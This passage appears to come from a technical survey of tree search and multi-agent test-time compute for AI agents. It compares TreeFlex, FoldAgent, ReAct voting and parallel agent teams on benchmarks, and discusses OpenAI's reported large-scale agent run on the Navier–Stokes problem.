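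Ji and colleagues choose fork points at random. *TreeHCA* (2026) reports that some other methods look for steps where the model was uncertain. AT²PO ranks the steps by the probabilities of the words the model chose and penalizes repeated forks from the same place. AEPO first makes one trial run, then uses the uncertainty in that run to divide the budget between new runs and forks.

### Adding a tree to a trained agent

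Li and colleagues trained an agent to run its own tree search. In TreeFlex, the model saves its progress as a node with a short summary. It later reads the summaries of all the nodes, picks a node to resume and writes an instruction for what to do there. The program restores that node, and the model continues with only that branch's history in its context. The search uses no scores or visit counts. The model reviews any answer it proposes against the other branches before accepting it.

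TreeFlex was tested on 150 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed document collection. Two versions of the same four-billion-parameter model were trained, one to use the tree and the other to work as an ordinary ReAct agent. The token counts for the votes are calculated from the average for one run.

| Method | Correct answers | Searches and pages read | Tokens written |
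|---|---|---|---|
| One ReAct run | 41.5% | 5.4 | 829 |
| Vote over five ReAct runs | 44.0% | 27.0 | about 4,100 |
| Vote over eight ReAct runs | 44.8% | about 43 | about 6,600 |
| One TreeFlex search | 48.8% | 30.4 | 5,677 |

This is good evidence for tree search, because eight ReAct runs used more searches and wrote more tokens but still scored four points lower. The eight runs kept finding the same material and together opened only 5.3 different documents per question. A larger context raised a single run's score only to 42.7%. However, the comparison leaves out the tokens that the models read, and a model that writes only 829 tokens over a whole run is not reasoning at length.

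For software repair, Li and colleagues compared TreeFlex with FoldAgent, which hands parts of a task to temporary branches and keeps only a report from each, using Qwen3.5-9B, a model that reasons before acting. After training, TreeFlex fixed 54.9% of the 500 checked bugs in SWE-bench Verified, and FoldAgent fixed 43.3%. But TreeFlex took 29.3 minutes per attempt and FoldAgent took 6.4. Three FoldAgent attempts would take about 19 minutes, and at least one of the three was correct for 57.8% of the bugs. Given a reliable way to choose among the attempts, repeating FoldAgent could have matched TreeFlex in less time.

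Before training, FoldAgent and TreeFlex performed almost equally once Li and colleagues told FoldAgent to divide its work into small steps. FoldAgent fixed 49.5% of the bugs in 21.9 minutes per attempt, compared with 51.1% in 24.8 minutes for TreeFlex. Training lowered this version's fix rate to 45.2%, probably because training rewarded it only when it formally declared the task finished, which the final test did not require. Part of TreeFlex's lead after training may therefore come from a better-designed reward.

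Going back to earlier states probably explains little of TreeFlex's success on software. The agent fixed more bugs after training, even though the share of attempts in which it went back fell from 43.0% to 12.2%. Saving progress, starting each stretch of work with a clear instruction and reviewing the result may have mattered more.

Other tests at a fixed budget also gave mixed results. BAVT beat parallel sampling when both used the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B and had the same number of tool calls. FML-bench ran every agent on the much stronger GPT-5.4 for the same number of steps. Greedy improvement did as well there as the best of the original tree searches, and MCTS tied for last. Search can still help a reasoning model, but tree search does not reliably help more than other uses of the same budget.

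### Runs with thousands of agents

The largest exploratory run that an AI company has described in some detail is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. On September 8, 2026, the company announced that about 10,000 agents had proved that the equations can produce a singularity, a point where the fluid's speed becomes infinite (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*). The agents ran on an unreleased model and took about 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and checking it.

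The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens while solving the problem, according to OpenAI figures that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on a weblog. That is roughly 270 messages and 13 million tokens per agent. OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). At GPT-6 Astra's public prices, the tokens would cost about $6.5 million. OpenAI had set its agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few others, and the whole effort used about 300 billion tokens, which would cost $15 million at the same prices.

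OpenAI has disclosed only the outline of the method. The agents tried different approaches and shared information as they worked, Politis reports in *OpenAI Says AI System Solved Navier-Stokes Problem in 88 Hours*. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to combine promising ideas, according to MENA Startup Digest. Neither account explains how the agents chose which idea to pursue, whether anything scored their unfinished work, or whether they could return to a saved state. The run could have included a tree search, or it could have been just a large group of agents sharing information. By contrast, Google DeepMind published AlphaProof's selection formula and its results at several budgets.

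There was also no comparison with fewer agents or agents organized differently, so the result cannot show how much the exchange of ideas contributed. A dispute over credit makes it even harder to judge how much the agents discovered on their own. OpenAI began the effort after its researchers heard rumors that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved.

A smaller experiment does compare ways of organizing many agents. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a 27-billion-parameter model a budget of 100 agents on 12 long tasks, including formal proofs and fast code for graphics chips. Ten separate teams of ten, with the best team's result used as the answer, beat 100 independent agents on ten of the tasks. The ten teams also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tried one. At the same dollar cost, the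 small teams beat a frontier model on half of the tasks.

Wang and colleagues explain this with a simple statistical model. Suppose independent agents score 50 on average, teams of ten score 65, and a team of 100 scores 70, all with a standard deviation of 10. The best of 100 independent agents would score about 75 and the best of ten teams about 80, while the team of 100 would score about 70 because it gets only one attempt. Working together raises the average score, and making several attempts raises the chance of an unusually good one. The method needs no search tree, but it needs a verifier that can score every finished attempt.
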